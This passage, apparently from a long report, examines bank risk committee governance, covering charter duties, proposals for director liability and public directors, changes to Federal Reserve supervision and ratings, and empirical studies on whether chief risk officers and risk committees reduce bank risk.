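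The count of six is generous, since only four charters contain a general duty, and BMO's concerns the bank's culture rather than its survival. TD's charter calls for a "sound" risk framework, which is not obviously different, and an appendix to the study labels it ambiguous.

The stronger clauses could matter in an argument. U.S. Bancorp's committee must question managers' proposals that could endanger the bank, and oppose them when necessary. JPMorgan's committee must not put the holding company's interests above those of its banks in a way that endangers the banks. Because JPMorgan's shareholders own the holding company, this comes close to requiring directors to put safety ahead of shareholders' interests, though no charter requires that outright.

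The Fed had less freedom over the committee's composition. It can set membership rules, but the Dodd-Frank Act gives it no power over how banks select directors, so shareholders still elect them. After the government rescued the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, however, their regulator appointed the directors.

Wishnick found that every bank in his sample gave risk committee members the same basic mix of cash and stock as other directors. In 2023, JPMorgan's directors each received $100,000 in cash and $250,000 in stock, and members of the risk committee received another $15,000 in cash, as did members of the audit committee. Across the 16 groups, stock ranged from half of basic pay at TD to more than three-quarters at Goldman Sachs. The study's figures show one small exception to equal treatment, at Morgan Stanley, which paid the chair of its risk committee $40,000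 extra and the chair of its audit committee $30,000 extra.

Directors who own stock share in the profit if a gamble succeeds, but they cannot lose more than the stock is worth. The Dodd-Frank Act required regulators to ban incentive pay that encourages inappropriate risks. They proposed rules in 2011 and 2016 but finalized neither. Some agencies tried again in 2024 without the Fed, whose chair, Jerome Powell, said he did not understand what problem the rule would solve.

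Personal liability is also weak. The Fed can penalize directors for unsafe practices, but in the cases about financial risk that Wishnick reviewed, it had acted against banks, not their committee members.

### Testing the argument

These findings support an argument with four premises:

- Shareholders of large banks want more risk than is good for the public.
- Directors, including independent ones, mainly serve shareholders.
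- Neither the Fed's rules nor most charters tell the risk committee to do otherwise.
- Giving the committee a public purpose would change its decisions.

If the first three are true, a committee can follow every rule and still approve risks that the public should not have to bear. The fourth is needed to conclude that reforming the committee would help.

Even the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, acknowledges that deposit insurance and access to Federal Reserve loans give banks an incentive to take more risk than they otherwise would. Shareholders therefore have a reason to want too much risk, though that reason has probably weakened at the largest banks since 2008. These banks now have more equity, and the economists Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu found that creditors now expect larger losses if one of them fails. Creditors who expect losses charge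 risky banks more interest, so shareholders bear some of the cost of the risk.

The law professors John Armour and Jeffrey Gordon raise a different doubt. Many bank shareholders also own shares in hundreds of other companies that would suffer in a financial crisis, so they may not want a bank to maximize its own share price at the expense of the financial system. But these wider interests have little influence on a board that judges itself by the bank's share price, and the incentive to gamble is still strong when a bank is close to failure.

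The law supports the claim that directors serve shareholders. Delaware's courts presume that directors make business decisions in good faith, and generally hold them liable for careless ones only if they were grossly negligent. But directors may want to take less risk than shareholders do. A diversified investor can absorb the loss if one bank fails, while a director may lose their reputation. Regulators can also fine directors or bar them from banking.

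The claim is accurate for the written rules. But examiners also talk to directors in private, and the Fed's guidance to them concerns safety and soundness. Wishnick acknowledges that outsiders cannot easily tell how much this influences a committee. The charters are one of the few visible signs, and most suggest that it has not influenced the committee's formal purpose.

The weakest premise is that a safety clause would change decisions. The study compares banks' charters, not their behavior. Cautious banks may be more likely to adopt a clause, so even a comparison of losses would not show whether the clause had an effect. The clause would be most useful when the danger is obvious, as with loans that have a 50% chance of wiping out the bank's equity. Most decisions are less clear. If a new business would raise the annual chance of failure from 0.5% to 0.6%, directors could not tell from a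 duty to preserve safety whether to approve it.

### What the Federal Reserve could change

Wishnick accepts that a statement of purpose must be backed by specific duties, and he outlines several changes the Fed could make under existing law. Charters would have to give priority to the bank's safety, "including when so doing may diverge from the interests of shareholders". The committee would approve how the bank sets and enforces its risk limits, and check that its dividend policy keeps the bank sound. Members would have to report safety concerns to supervisors.

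He draws on proposals for paying bank executives. Sanjai Bhagat, Brian Bolton and Roberta Romano would make executives hold their stock until a few years after they leave, so that they lose money if their decisions ruin the bank later. Frederick Tung would pay them partly in subordinated debt, which a failed bank repays only after its other debts. Either method could apply to the risk committee. A director would earn nothing extra on subordinated debt if a gamble succeeded but could lose all of it if the gamble failed, so a director paid only in debt might also reject risks worth taking.

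The Fed could also act against individual directors who knowingly let a failing bank gamble, though this might discourage good candidates from joining the committee. The duty to report to supervisors also has a drawback, because managers may tell directors less if they expect directors to pass it on. Wishnick presents these measures as options and does not argue for any one combination.

### A wider duty for directors

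Other reformers would change whom directors legally serve. Macey and O'Hara (2003), in *The Corporate Governance of Banks*, proposed that bank directors owe duties to creditors as well as shareholders. Before approving a decision, directors would have to find out whether it would

- make the bank less able to pay its debts on time;
- materially increase the variability of the returns on its investments; or
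- materially reduce its capital.

Creditors, including the deposit insurer, could sue directors personally for losses caused by a breach. The insurer can already sue the directors of failed banks, but a 1989 federal law guarantees it a claim only for gross negligence or worse, and leaves any stricter standard to the states.

In the 1940s case *Litwin v. Allen*, a court held a bank's directors personally liable for an imprudent deal to buy bonds that the seller could buy back. The court reasoned that banks serve the public as well as their shareholders, so their directors must take more care than directors of other companies.

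Company lawyers object that directors who must serve several groups will make worse decisions, because they will spend their time seeking compromises. A stricter duty might also deter people with something to lose from becoming directors. Macey and O'Hara think this would be a serious danger only if the standard were unclear or the courts unpredictable. But by their own account, American courts have tended to raise the standard for bank directors after waves of failures and relax it in good times, so a director could reasonably worry about which standard would apply.

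Macey and O'Hara (2016) later argued in *Bank corporate governance* for holding bank directors to a professional standard instead of the amateur one that applies to directors generally. Risk committees would need a "banking expert", and every director would have to understand banking. These changes would make directors more competent but would not by themselves determine whose interests directors should serve.

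Steven Schwarcz, another law professor, would make this an explicit duty to the public. Managers of companies whose failure could damage the financial system would have to take that damage into account. He complains that risk committees are not required to reduce such harm, which he considers their most important job.

Daniel Tarullo, a Federal Reserve governor, discussed broadening directors' duties in a 2014 speech, *Corporate Governance and Prudential Regulation*. He referred to an academic proposal to make boards liable for simple negligence (ordinary carelessness) in overseeing risk, as Schwartz (2014) reports in *To What Extent Should Regulators Dictate How Bank Boards Oversee Risk?* Wishnick doubts that a new duty would be enough by itself, because elections, investors' votes and business education would still push directors to favour shareholders.

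### Public directors

In what she calls a thought experiment, Omarova would put the government on the board. Congress would require each important financial company to issue the government one special "golden share," which would have a nominal value of $1 and normally pay no dividends. Britain kept golden shares in companies such as British Telecom and Jaguar when it privatized them in the 1980s, so it could block certain decisions.

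The share would entitle the government to permanent directors, with seats on the risk and audit committees. These directors would owe their main legal duty to the taxpaying public. In normal times they would mostly watch and ask for information, although the company might need their approval for its risk policy or executive pay.

The government's directors would gain much greater powers when warning signs appeared. These might include low capital, a sudden increase in one kind of asset, or rapid growth in lending across the economy. The directors could then veto any decision of the board or shareholders, suspend dividends, remove managers and have risk staff report directly to them. They would give up these powers once the danger had passed.

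A public director could have helped someone like Michael Roseman at MF Global by vetoing the higher limit on the firm's bond position. Omarova expects the mere presence of such directors to strengthen risk and compliance managers by giving them an ally from outside the company.

The plan would work only if the public directors recognized the danger, and regulators missed much of it before 2008. She argues that insiders would get information sooner than regulators do, but examiners already read large banks' internal reports, so the veto is probably the bigger change. She also describes the powers as temporary, which is hard to reconcile with her suggestion that size alone should trigger them at every "too big to fail" bank. Those banks would remain under stronger government control until they shrank.

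Hilary Allen, also a law professor, has proposed a group of public directors, according to Wishnick. They would be harder to isolate than a single government representative but would also bring the government closer to running the bank. Both plans would need an act of Congress.

### Limits from outside the boardroom

Many scholars, including Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, think governments should leave boards to pursue profit and control the harm with taxes, capital requirements or limits on what companies may do. Capital requirements have the advantage of changing what shareholders want, as in the earlier example, without changing the board.

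The United States once did this more directly. Under an 1863 law, shareholders of a failed national bank could lose their investment and also owe up to the face value of their shares. Senator John Sherman said this discouraged shareholders and directors from "hazardous operations". But thousands of banks failed between 1929 and 1933, and the rule ruined many small investors who had no say in how the banks were run. Congress began to abolish the rule in 1933, when it created federal deposit insurance.

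NYU's *Corporate Governance for Banking Institutions Is Different* warns that as regulatory requirements accumulate, directors become less able to concentrate on the areas they think need attention.

Wishnick replies that outside limits would be better if governments could be relied on to impose them. After the bank failures of 2023, the Fed put most of its effort into stricter capital requirements, known as the Basel III endgame, and backed away when banks campaigned against them. Regulators returned to the subject in March 2026, as Allexon, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Simpson Thacher Discusses Basel III Endgame Evolution*. Wishnick argues that it makes sense to have several overlapping measures when nobody can be confident that any one of them will survive or work.

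This is a good reason to keep governance rules alongside capital requirements, but a weaker reason to expect much from the governance rules. Overlapping measures help most when they fail for different reasons, and a campaign that defeats capital requirements could also defeat new rules on directors' pay. Urska Velikonja, a law professor, has argued that politicians often adopt board reforms in place of stronger regulation. If she is right, a new committee charter could make it easier for them to avoid raising capital requirements.

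McCormick's *What Boards Should Know About the Regulatory Reset* (2026) reports that American regulators have recently shifted their attention from banks' procedures to material financial risks. This shift addresses part of Wishnick's complaint, his objection to rules that reward good procedure whatever the risk. But regulators who want to interfere less in how banks govern themselves are unlikely to rewrite committee charters.

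## How supervisors judge boards and enforce the rules

Supervisors usually press a bank in private to improve its risk committee. Outsiders often learn about a problem only after the bank has failed for years to fix it.

### From a finding to a penalty

An examiner who finds a minor shortcoming can make a supervisory observation, which does not bind the bank. A more serious one leads to a matter requiring attention (MRA), a confidential written finding that explains to managers and directors what is wrong and what would count as fixing it. If the problem is urgent, the Federal Reserve issues a matter requiring immediate attention (MRIA). It can also lower the bank's rating or begin an enforcement action, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*. At the end of 2025, the eight American banking groups classed as globally systemically important had 121 MRAs and MRIAs outstanding,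 an average of about 15 each.

Regulators can enforce the rules informally, through private agreements with a bank, or formally, through public and binding actions. Many formal actions rest on section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, which lets regulators order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound practice" and, in serious cases, fine the bank. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) can also end a bank's deposit insurance.

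Section 8 also covers directors and officers. A director who recklessly takes part in an unsafe practice can be fined up to $25,000 a day, before adjustments for inflation, if the practice is part of a pattern, causes more than a minimal loss or brings the director a gain (OCC, 2026). Removing a director or banning them from the industry is harder, because the regulator generally has to prove misconduct that resulted in harm or personal gain and that involved either dishonesty or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety.

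Regulators can also limit a bank's growth. The Fed capped Wells Fargo's total assets in 2018, but it more often restricts expansion through its ratings of banks. A limit on acquisitions may get executives' attention sooner than a fine, because it interferes with their own plans, while shareholders pay the fine.

### What the Federal Reserve expects of directors

Examiners use the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Board of Directors' Effectiveness* (2021), also known as SR 21-3, to judge the boards of American groups with at least $100 billion in assets. The Fed wrote it partly because its earlier demands had accumulated. Supervisory letters contained more than 170 expectations of boards, according to McKinsey's *It's time for US bank boards to reassess their effectiveness*. In a letter that RegAlert reproduces, the Fed explained that some of these expectations concerned tasks outside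 a board's core responsibilities, and others did not clearly separate directors' duties from those of senior managers.

The Federal Reserve (2017) first proposed guidance to separate the two sets of duties. By the time it finished in 2021, it had reviewed 27 letters. It revised 12, made nine inactive and kept six, according to Mayer Brown's *US FRB Finalizes Board Effectiveness Guidance* (2021). SR 21-3 describes five attributes of an effective board.

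An effective board approves a strategy and a risk appetite that fit each other. The risk appetite must be detailed enough for the CRO to base limits on it. If the bank wants to enter a new business, directors should consider how much risk it would add and whether the bank's controls could handle it. This goes further than Regulation YY.

The board also takes charge of the information it receives. Directors should tell managers when reports are incomplete, badly organized or too long, and help set the agenda. They should also look for information outside meetings, including from staff more than one level below the chief executive and from the Fed's supervisors. JPMorgan's risk committee learned about the London trades from the press rather than from the bank's managers.

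The third attribute is holding senior managers accountable. Directors should allow time for candid debate, look into persistent weaknesses, and challenge managers' recommendations when the information behind them has gaps. They should also set goals for managers and consider the results when setting pay. The chief executive and the heads of businesses should have both financial and nonfinancial goals, while the CRO and the chief auditor should have nonfinancial ones.

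Fourth, the board supports the independence and stature of the risk unit and internal audit. The Fed expects the risk committee to talk directly to the CRO, oversee the unit's budget and staffing, and investigate why the bank breached its limits. The board should act if decision-makers ignore the risk unit's views. For example, Lehman executives kept sending Madelyn Antoncic out of the room, and a director following this guidance might have asked them why.

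Under the last attribute, the board should look for candidates with suitable skills, enough time and no troubling conflicts of interest. It should also assess its own and its committees' weaknesses, and hire outside advisers where its members lack expertise.

The Fed drew these attributes from its supervisors' experience, not from a statistical study of which boards avoided losses. They are also only guidance, so SR 21-3 matters mainly because examiners use it when they rate a bank's governance. It is probably still in effect, since it was on the Fed's website without a notice of withdrawal in January 2026 and the operating principles the Fed updated in April do not rescind it.

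### Effective challenge

Supervisors often say they want "effective challenge" or "credible challenge". In SR 21-3, the Fed expects directors to challenge managers but uses neither phrase. In 2011 guidance on financial models, the Fed and the OCC described effective challenge as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get the model changed. They wrote that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

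Those conditions apply equally to a boardroom. Antoncic lacked influence at Lehman, and MF Global's directors knew much less about bonds than Jon Corzine did.

Examiners find effective challenge hard to verify because they mostly see indirect evidence of it. Minutes may leave out a sharp argument, as Lehman's perhaps did, and a company secretary can write up a cursory discussion as a thorough one. A better sign is a proposal that managers changed or withdrew after directors questioned it. But a lack of such proposals doesn't necessarily mean that challenge is weak, since managers who know their directors well may never bring them a plan they would reject.

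### How the Federal Reserve rates large banks

The Fed gives each large banking group three ratings: for capital, for liquidity, and for governance and controls. Its view of the board feeds into the last of these. Each rating has four possible grades:

- Broadly Meets Expectations, for a group strong enough to stay safe in a range of conditions, including stressful ones;
- Conditionally Meets Expectations, for one with material weaknesses that could endanger it if it does not fix them in the normal course of business;
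- Deficient-1, for one whose deficiencies put its prospects of staying safe at significant risk; and
- Deficient-2, for one whose deficiencies threaten its safety now or have already made it unsafe.

The grades determine whether the group counts as "well managed". A well-managed group can underwrite and deal in securities and can buy certain financial companies without the Fed's advance approval, provided its banks are also well managed and it meets other conditions, such as having enough capital. A group that loses the status may have to pause its expansion plans.

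Until January 2026, a group with even one Deficient-1 grade could not count as well managed. The Fed's board voted six to one in November 2025 to change this (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). A group can now have one Deficient-1 and still count as well managed if its other two grades are at least Conditionally Meets Expectations.

Suppose a group with $300 billion in assets has plenty of capital and adequate liquidity, but its risk unit has too few people to check whether traders are keeping to their limits, and the risk committee has not noticed. The outcome depends on how seriously examiners take the problem and whether they find others.

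| Capital | Liquidity | Governance and controls | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly Meets | Conditionally Meets | Conditionally Meets | Well managed | Well managed |
| Broadly Meets | Conditionally Meets | Deficient-1 | Not well managed | Well managed |
| Broadly Meets | Deficient-1 | Deficient-1 | Not well managed | Not well managed |
| Broadly Meets | Conditionally Meets | Deficient-2 | Not well managed | Not well managed |

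Under the old definition, if examiners graded governance Deficient-1, the group would have needed the Fed's approval before buying a small stockbroker, and the Fed would have presumed that the group should face an enforcement action. Under the new definition, the group may be able to buy the stockbroker without prior approval, and the Fed decides case by case whether to take action. The group still has a reason to hire more risk staff, because it would lose the status if it received a second Deficient-1, but the reason is weaker than before.

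In the third quarter of 2025, 17 of the 36 holding companies rated under this system were not well managed, according to Chaffee, Hewko and colleagues (2025), in *Final Notice Adopting Revisions to the Large Financial Institution Rating System*. These Fed staff members estimated that the revisions would raise seven of the 17 to well managed. Only three of the seven would gain the full legal benefits of that status, because the others owned a bank that was not well managed. The staff acknowledged that companies might take more risk because they would have less reason to fix a single deficiency.

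Campbell (2026) reported in *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* that roughly 80% of large banking groups were rated well managed under the new system. The new definition of "well managed" alone would have raised the share from 53% to 72%, so better grades probably account for some of the increase.

The Federal Reserve (2025) argued that a group with one deficiency is usually robust enough overall, and that no other rating system it uses lets one component decide the outcome. Opponents replied that, by law, a company that receives a management rating must have a satisfactory one to count as well managed, and that the governance grade is effectively a management rating. The Fed answered that all three grades cover different aspects of management. This may be a sound reading of the law, but only the governance grade covers the board's effectiveness. In a dissent published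 by the Federal Reserve (2025), Governor Michael Barr wrote that the change would "weaken large bank oversight" and make large banks less accountable.

### Citigroup and Deutsche Bank

In August 2020, Citibank accidentally sent almost $900 million of its own money to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon, when it meant to pass on an interest payment of about $8 million. Two months later, the OCC fined Citibank $400 million for long-standing failures in risk management, data and internal controls. The OCC also required the bank to get the agency's consent before major acquisitions, and reserved the right to demand changes in senior management and the board if progress was too slow. The Fed issued a separate order to the parent company, Citigroup, which had not corrected problems the Fed had already pointed out. Citigroup's directors had to explain how they would hold senior managers accountable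 for fixing those problems.

Citigroup had a risk committee and a CRO throughout, and the group's chairman, John Dugan, had once run the OCC. In July 2024 the two regulators fined the group another $136 million because it had made too little progress, especially on the quality of its data. The OCC also required Citibank to show that it was devoting enough resources to the work, and withdrew this requirement in December 2025.

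In a similar case, the Fed fined Deutsche Bank and its American businesses $186 million in July 2023, mainly because they had made too little progress under orders from 2015 and 2017 on sanctions and money laundering. A separate agreement required the bank to improve governance, risk management and controls across its US operations.

These orders gave directors considerable work but penalized none of them personally, which fits the pattern Wishnick found. One reason is that removing someone requires a high standard of proof. Another is that a board decides collectively, so it is hard to show which director should have stopped a problem that built up over ten years. The OCC's threat to change Citibank's board avoided that difficulty, but the OCC never publicly acted on it.

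### The shift to material financial risk

In October 2025 the Fed told its examiners, in *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Aiken and Williams, 2025), to concentrate on material financial risks and not to devote "excessive attention to processes, procedures, and documentation" that do not threaten a bank's safety. An April 2026 memo, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026), replaced that statement and set stricter tests.

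Examiners can now base an MRA on a threat to a bank's safety only if the deficiency has caused significant financial harm or would create "a significant probability of significant harm" if the bank did not correct it. Significant harm would include a loss that left the bank less than well capitalized or a large outflow of cash within a short time. An enforcement action for an unsafe practice requires an abnormal probability of abnormal harm, where abnormal means substantially higher than significant.

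The OCC and the FDIC adopted comparable standards in a binding rule in August 2026, effective 2 November. According to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), a practice is now unsafe or unsound only if it departs from prudent standards and either has already materially harmed the bank or is likely to cause material financial harm to the bank or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Some courts had used a looser definition from 1966, which required only that abnormal risk or loss be a possible consequence. The Fed did not join the rule and relies on guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). A future Fed could therefore reverse its version more easily.

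Suppose a risk committee meets every quarter and keeps full minutes, but for three years it has approved every request for a higher limit without asking a question. It has probably not violated Regulation YY, so Fed examiners could issue an MRA only if they showed a significant probability of significant harm. If the committee had skipped a quarterly meeting, examiners could issue one for breaking the rule, even if little harm was likely. A reform meant to reduce attention to procedure may therefore leave examiners better able to enforce procedures than to demand effective challenge.

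The memo also doesn't say how high a probability must be to count as significant, so a one-in-twenty chance each year of a disastrous loss might or might not qualify. Examiners need only enough evidence to make their estimate plausible, and a written warning from the CRO could be part of that evidence.

Other changes make it easier for a bank to avoid or close findings. If the bank finds a problem itself and promptly starts a reasonable repair, examiners will normally make an observation instead of issuing an MRA. They should usually accept the word of a competent internal audit unit that a repair is complete, and close the finding without waiting to see whether the repair lasts. If the repair does not last, they can issue a new finding. In February 2026 the Fed also began reviewing existing MRAs about safety and soundness, closing or downgrading those that did not fit the new approach.

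### The CAMELS rating

Regulators rate individual banks, but not holding companies, under a system called CAMELS, named after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They score each component, and the bank overall, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The system comes from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which federal and state regulators agree on common standards.

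In May 2026 the FFIEC (2026) proposed to stop giving management "special consideration" in the overall rating. Examiners would generally rate management 3 or worse for weak risk management only if it resulted in material financial risk, though unreliable financial reports or serious violations of the law could also lead to such a rating. The management rating would no longer take into account how well managers respond to the recommendations of auditors and supervisors. Slow responses were central to the cases against Citigroup and Deutsche Bank.

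Industry groups wanted tighter limits on downgrades and suggested that regulators might drop the management rating, according to Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'*. Banks, credit unions and supervisors complained that the proposal left "material financial risk" undefined (Campbell 2026, *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire*).

The FFIEC (2026) announced the final version of its revisions to the CAMELS rating system on 4 December, keeping the emphasis on material risks. Its member agencies still have to adopt it. Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026) reported that the OCC expects to issue its own proposal shortly and will use the existing system until then.

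### Whether weak governance comes before losses

Michelle Bowman, who leads supervision at the Fed, argues for these changes in *Modernizing financial regulation* (2026). Silicon Valley Bank had dozens of outstanding findings when it failed, yet supervisors had not sufficiently understood or acted on the risks that destroyed it. She concludes that "more findings do not equal better supervision". Examiners and managers have limited time, and a bank that must answer thirty criticisms may start with the easiest.

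The failure supports her point about numbers, but it is weaker evidence that examiners should pay less attention to governance. Examiners may have raised the right problems but failed to insist on fixes. If so, stronger enforcement would have helped more than fewer findings.

Critics argue that poor governance is an early warning, and that by the time a weakness shows up in capital or earnings, the bank may have little time left to correct it. Rossi (2026) argues in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* that less scrutiny of management would keep regulators from seeing future problems. Others told the OCC and the FDIC that weak policies and procedures can predict financial trouble. The agencies replied that the commenters had not demonstrated this and that it did not match the agencies' experience.

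Research partly supports the critics. The FFIEC's review found that CAMELS ratings contain important information about banks that balance sheets and public documents do not. That is a reason to value examiners' judgment, but it does not show that the management rating in particular predicts losses. The FFIEC also found that the management rating influenced overall ratings more than any other component did, especially in recent years. Banks see this as a sign that examiners gave management too much weight. It could also mean that most banks had sound finances in those years and differed mainly in how well they were run.

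Citigroup would be a difficult case under the new tests. Even if it had never recovered the money it sent to Revlon's lenders, the loss would have been less than 1% of its equity, so regulators could not have used it alone to show that weak controls endangered the bank. They would have needed to estimate the likelihood and cost of a much larger failure. Much of the information for such an estimate comes from the bank, and regulators were criticizing Citigroup for unreliable data.

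## What statistical studies show about risk-taking

A risk committee or a CRO restrains executives if the bank takes less risk than the executives would have chosen without one. Researchers cannot observe that alternative, so they compare banks with each other, or the same bank at different times, and try to rule out other reasons for any difference in risk.

### Measuring risk

The studies mostly rely on four measures:

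- volatility, which is how widely a bank's share price moves from day to day;
- tail risk, the average fall in the share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 13 days;
- loan losses, including loans that borrowers have stopped repaying; and
- the use of derivatives, such as the contracts behind JPMorgan's London loss.

Share prices measure only the losses that fall on shareholders, not those that fall on the public. In the earlier example, the risky book's bad outcome left loans worth 84, which wiped out the shareholders and cost the insurance fund 11. If the loans had been worth only 60, the fund would have paid 35, but shareholders would have lost no more. Share prices also reflect only the dangers that investors notice. Loan losses don't depend on what investors notice, but they may not appear until years after the bank made the loans.

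A useful committee may also leave total risk unchanged, by stopping deals that pay too little for their risk and approving others that pay more. Stulz and colleagues look for this effect using the Sharpe ratio, which is a share's return above that of a safe investment, divided by the share's volatility. If a bank's shares return 8% in a year when safe investments pay 2%, and their volatility is 20%, the ratio is 0.3. A higher ratio means that shareholders earn more for the risk they take, but it does not necessarily mean that the bank is safer for anyone else.

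### Why a simple comparison misleads

Suppose there are 20 banks, 10 cautious and 10 aggressive. On the worst days, a cautious bank's shares fall by 3% on average and an aggressive bank's by 6%. Eight of the cautious banks and two of the aggressive ones have a CRO, but the CROs have no effect on risk. Average tail risk is then 3.6% at banks with a CRO and 5.4% at banks without one. A researcher who simply compared the two groups would conclude that CROs cut tail risk by a third.

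If the aggressive banks were instead the ones that hired CROs, because they had more risk to manage, the two figures would be reversed and it would be just as easy to conclude, mistakenly, that CROs make banks riskier.

Real banks show signs of both patterns. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, found that banks with less capital and larger derivatives businesses had stronger risk functions, as one would expect if riskier businesses need more control. But banks whose shares fell most sharply on bad days in 1998, the year of the Russian financial crisis, had weaker risk functions over the following decade and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. This suggests that some banks have a lasting taste for risk, seen in both what they buy and how little they spend on controls.

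### Strong risk functions before the 2008 crisis

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied 72 large American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They combined six features of each company into an index of how strong and independent its risk function was. Four features concern the CRO: whether the company had one, whether the CRO was an executive officer, whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives, and how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board committee that oversaw risk: whether it had an independent member with experience in finance, and whether it met more often than the average committee.

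Companies that scored higher before the crisis had less tail risk during it. A score one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between companies, was associated with 10.6% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, the difference was between 5.4% and 13.2%, depending on the method. Average tail risk, the typical fall on a very bad day, was 4.7%, so a score that much higher would correspond to a fall of between 4.1% and 4.4%. Companies with higher scores also had fewer bad loans and better profits during the crisis.

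The 13.2% figure comes from comparing each company with itself over time. This removes the effect of company traits that never change, such as a lasting culture of caution, but it does not account for a company becoming more cautious and therefore both strengthening its risk function and selling risky assets.

To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each company's score from how much other companies of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. A later change in a company's own attitude to risk could not have caused those earlier changes elsewhere. Higher predicted scores still went with lower tail risk. However, companies of similar size may have faced the same pressure from supervisors, which could have reduced their risk directly. The researchers think that strong risk functions restrain risk-taking, but that changing attitudes to risk also explain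 part of the pattern and the two effects are very hard to separate.

Their index also measures something different from what Congress later required. They counted equivalent posts as CROs, so every company in the sample had a CRO by 2008, and in some companies the audit committee oversaw risk. High scores came mostly from the CRO's rank and pay and from the directors' experience and activity. When the researchers tested the CRO's relative pay and the quality of the directors' oversight separately, neither had a clear link to changes in tail risk within a company. Their results support having a strong risk function, but they do not show which parts of it a government should require.

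Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied reporting lines in a larger sample of 372 American banks, many of them small, from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose CRO reported directly to the board had better share returns and return on equity than other banks, while those whose CRO reported to the chief executive did worse. Having a separate risk committee made no difference in the study's main tests.

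This supports the critics who say that a chief executive can control a CRO who reports to them. But it does not test the dual reporting that Regulation YY requires, and a board that wanted to hear from the CRO directly may also have been more careful in other ways.

Aebi and colleagues also measured performance rather than risk, and a safer bank can perform worse. They cite a study by David Erkens and others of 296 financial firms in 30 countries, in which firms with more independent boards had worse share returns during the crisis. One reason was that these firms raised more equity, which transferred wealth from existing shareholders to creditors. A board that made its bank safer in this way would appear ineffective in a study of share returns.

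### Chief risk officers and derivatives

Appointing a CRO may even encourage some kinds of risk. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) followed large American banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that those that appointed CROs then made more use of new and complex derivatives. The study covered 157 banks, according to Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017).

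The researchers, who are sociologists, propose that CROs came to the job aiming to maximize the return on a given amount of risk rather than minimize risk. Suppose a trading desk is allowed to lose up to $100 million, but its managers normally stop at $70 million because they do not fully trust their own estimates. A CRO with better measurements might tell them they can go to $95 million. The desk would stay within its limit but have much less room for error. Kim Pernell, the lead author, told the American Sociological Association that CROs came to think such margins did not serve shareholders, and saw derivatives as a way to bring risk close to the permitted limit.

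They also suggest that other managers became less careful once the bank had a CRO. They relate this to moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something responsible to feel freer to behave badly. A manager who would once have worried about a trade may now assume that its risk is the CRO's job.

These explanations are plausible, and the first fits Wishnick's account of how risk managers gain authority. But a bank that planned to expand its derivatives business had good reason to hire a CRO first, so the hiring may not have caused the expansion. Banks also use derivatives to protect themselves against losses, so greater use does not always mean greater risk. The study does not necessarily contradict Ellul and Yerramilli, because it concerns the appointment of a CRO and their index mostly reflects how much power the CRO and the committee had.

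### Banks that the law forced to act

The Dodd-Frank Act required some banks to create a risk committee or appoint a CRO. This let researchers study the effects of these measures with less bias from banks choosing for themselves whether to adopt them. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, tested whether the requirements reduced risk and found no evidence that they did.

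Their main method is called difference-in-differences. Among banks large enough to need a committee, they compared the change in risk at those that had none when the law passed in July 2010 with the change at those that already had one. These invented figures for daily share price volatility show how the method works.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks forced to create a committee | 3.0% | 1.8% | −1.2 points |
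| Banks that already had one | 3.3% | 1.9% | −1.4 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | +0.2 points |

Risk fell a lot at banks that created a committee (first row), but it fell even more at banks that already had one, probably because the financial crisis had ended. The comparison therefore does not suggest that the new committees reduced risk, since that would have meant a larger fall at the banks that created them.

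The real results looked much like this. An earlier version of the study, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), compared 14 banks that had to create a risk committee with 38 that already had one. Risk fell in both groups, slightly more in the second, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The method assumes that risk would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the law. That is doubtful here, because risk had risen more during the crisis at the banks that already had committees, so it had further to fall afterwards. A larger fall at those banks could hide a real benefit at the others. But when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009, they still found no effect on volatility.

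The researchers could compare only four banks that had to appoint a CRO with 19 that already had one. Volatility at the four rose relative to the others by 23% of its typical level. This result is unreliable because it is based on so few banks and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out the crisis years.

They also used regression discontinuity, which compares banks on either side of the size threshold. A bank with $10.5 billion in assets should be much like one with $9.5 billion, except that when the law took effect only the larger one needed a committee. If committees reduce risk, risk should drop suddenly at $10 billion. The researchers compared banks with $3 billion to $17 billion in assets and allowed for the effect of size. They chose the lower limit because one of the Federal Reserve's size tiers begins there. They found no clear drop. They could not use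 this method for CROs, because there were hardly any suitable banks near the $50 billion threshold.

*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of the final study, which extends the data to 2018, reports 120 versions of these tests. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of them and significantly higher in 14%. The other 83% showed no significant effect. With this many tests, chance alone could easily produce a few that show lower risk. The larger number showing higher risk is weak evidence of harm, because the tests reuse the same small set of banks and so tend to give similar results.

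### Banks that chose a committee

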